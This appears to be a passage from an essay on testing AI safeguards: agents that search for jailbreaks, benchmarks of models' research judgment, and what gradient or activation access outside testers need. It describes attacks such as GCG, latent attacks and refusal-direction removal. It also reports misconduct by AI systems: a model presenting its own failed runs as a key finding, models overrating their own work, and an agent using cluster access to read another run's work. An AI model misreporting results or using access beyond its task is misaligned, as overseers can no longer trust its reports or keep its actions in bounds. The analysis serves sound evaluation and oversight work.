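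*Claudini* argues that any new defense should at least withstand attacks developed by agents. This is a sensible standard when a defender can run the same agents on the defense before release. But the agents only search for attacks, so withstanding the ones they find would not bound the worst case. The researchers expect stronger attacks from better agents and from setups that let the agents examine partial results.

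The researchers also see little potential for serious misuse, because their methods need gradients and are not a large advance in jailbreak strength. The gradient requirement protects closed models but does little to protect open ones, because attackers already have the weights and can download the code the researchers released.

### Choosing experiments and judging findings

The agents in *Claudini* got a score after every run and could try to improve it. A person testing a new defense often has to decide which experiment to run without such a score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, including making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test described each experiment, and a second AI wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions and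 with the same coding AI. The best human attempt on each problem was the baseline.

The score is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a result / computing time the model needs to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 scored a multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

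These problems were easier to score than a test of a safeguard's worst case, because each had a fast and reliable measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four problems, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall was not statistically significant with so few problems, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had kept their scoring method. Still, the result is consistent with the worry that agents rely on a clear score.

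The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A tester who did the same would have repeated the mistake made in the early tests of TAR, where single runs missed attacks that succeeded only sometimes.

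The models were also weak on novelty, but so were the human experts. The researchers found no invented method in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions, 92% of which tuned or combined existing techniques. The lack of new ideas in *Claudini* may therefore reflect this kind of research as much as it reflects AI.

Models seem to find it harder to judge findings than to choose experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), a study of tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, describes a pilot experiment by GPT-6 Astra. The model set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A tester makes the same error by treating the failure of a broken attack as evidence that a safeguard is robust.

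The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent be the only reviewer of its own test.

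### Whether judgment will remain human work

One view is that the expertise needed will shift from writing attacks to specifying tests and interpreting results. *Claudini* fits this view well, since agents wrote and tuned the algorithms while people chose the score, held out the test data and decided which improvements were legitimate. A tester working this way needs to know less about programming GCG and more about why a low loss can be misleading.

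Evidence from other kinds of research supports the same conclusion. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide a closer comparison in *TASTE*, a benchmark separate from *TasteVal*. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

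The 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is less informative than it looks. The human standard is also unreliable, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score, from researchers who were confident after discussion. If experts often disagree about which safety experiment is worth running, a model's choice isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from theirs.

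The opposing view is that models will also learn to specify and interpret tests. Epoch has already dropped one chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Baig and colleagues expect future models to be able to close the gap in judging proposals. Fable 5 already reached 69% on pairs of proposals written in answer to different questions.

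Researchers could also turn parts of interpretation into scored tasks. They could build defenses with known flaws, such as rounding that hides the gradient, and check whether an agent finds the flaws. They could also mix models that have hidden knowledge with models that never learned it, and grade the agent on telling them apart. Training on many such cases might teach an agent to repeat runs, question its own setup and choose good controls, but it would not teach the agent to recognize kinds of flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

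As of late 2026, the evidence favors the first view, but *TasteVal* shows such rapid change that the division of labor may not last. A credible claim that a safeguard is strong still requires an expert who can diagnose a failed attack.

Attackers can succeed with less expertise than testers need. They need only one success, and they can recognize compliance by reading the answer, although judging whether dangerous instructions are correct takes knowledge of the subject. Testers who report no successes have to explain why the attacks failed. Agents that make it easy to run many attacks may therefore lower the skill needed to break an open model sooner than the skill needed to show that a model is safe.

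### Computing with weights that stay on the developer's servers

Even a skilled tester can't compute gradients on a closed model without access. Casper and colleagues propose protecting developers who grant it technically, with an interface that runs the tester's computations remotely; physically, with a secure research environment; and legally, by binding auditors to confidentiality in ways that other industries already use.

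A remote interface would give testers de facto white-box access, but different attacks need different things from it.

| Test | What the servers do | What the tester needs back |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Compute gradients at the input, then test token swaps | The loss at each step and complete answers |
| Embedding or latent attack | Update vectors or activations within a stated limit | The loss, the size of the gradients and complete answers |
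| Removal of the refusal direction | Average activations, then subtract the direction | Answers with and without the change |
| Fine-tuning | Train a temporary copy of the model | Scores and answers at several points in training |

The simplest interface would offer each attack as a ready-made program and return only a success rate. This would leak little information but make a failed attack very hard to diagnose. If circuit breakers had been available only through such an interface, testers could have reproduced the original low success rate on Llama-3 without learning that a better search raised it more than fivefold. To discover that, they would have needed to see the outputs and rewrite the attack.

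Letting testers run their own code solves this problem, but it can expose the model's weights, which testers can work out from numbers inside the model. A layer of the model multiplies a vector x by a matrix W. A tester who can set x = (1, 0) and see the result learns the first column of W, and x = (0, 1) gives the second. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, 4,096 such queries recover the whole matrix. Testers who can't choose x could still solve for W if they saw enough different inputs and their outputs.

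Limiting how much data leaves the servers makes it harder to copy a model. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so copying them in full under a limit of one megabyte per run would take 140,000 runs. Such a limit doesn't protect small secrets, such as a refusal direction with 8,192 numbers, which takes up 16 kilobytes.

An adversarial suffix found with the model's own gradients fits on one line, and anyone who learns it can type it into the public product. The developer therefore has to protect the test results as well as the weights, and the tester has to report a vulnerability before publishing anything that others could use.

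On-site work avoids some of these trade-offs. Testers use the developer's machines in a controlled room, where they can inspect activations freely, and leave with only the results that the developer has reviewed. But they depend on the developer for hardware, software and time. The developer shouldn't be able to use its security review to remove an embarrassing attack success rate.

AI agents complicate both arrangements. An agent that helps a tester rewrite attacks has to run inside the secure environment, or the activations and outputs it needs must go to an outside server. Claudini's agents had unrestricted permissions on their computing cluster, and one used its access to read another run's work. An agent running in an environment that holds a company's private weights would need much narrower permissions and a log of everything it did.

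### What access outside testers have had

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as the public knew, developers who worked with outside auditors had given them only black-box access and limited documentation. AI audits had no widely accepted standards at the time, and calls for audits often didn't specify what access auditors should have. The researchers also describe industry lobbying against deeper access. In 2021 comments on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

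US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required developers of certain models to share their test results with the federal government. A company could have shared the results of its own white-box tests without letting outsiders compute gradients on its model. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for evaluating harmful capabilities. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

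METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 shows why the details of access matter. Before Anthropic released the model, METR tested its capabilities over 10 business days through an API, which lets a program send requests to the model. METR focused on whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and did not assess its alignment. METR worked without pay and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

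An API can return only text, or it can also return token probabilities, activations and gradients, so the term "API access" doesn't establish which attacks METR could have run. The UK AI Security Institute's study with Che and colleagues doesn't show what access government testers get to closed models, because it used versions of an open one.

The exact wording of current rules and agreements therefore matters, both in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and in developers' agreements with government institutes in the UK and the US. If a provision requires only "access", a developer might satisfy it with a text interface. To guarantee the tests in the table above, the provision would have to specify access to gradients, the ability to read and change activations, and fine-tuning, and give testers enough time to find out why their first attack failed.
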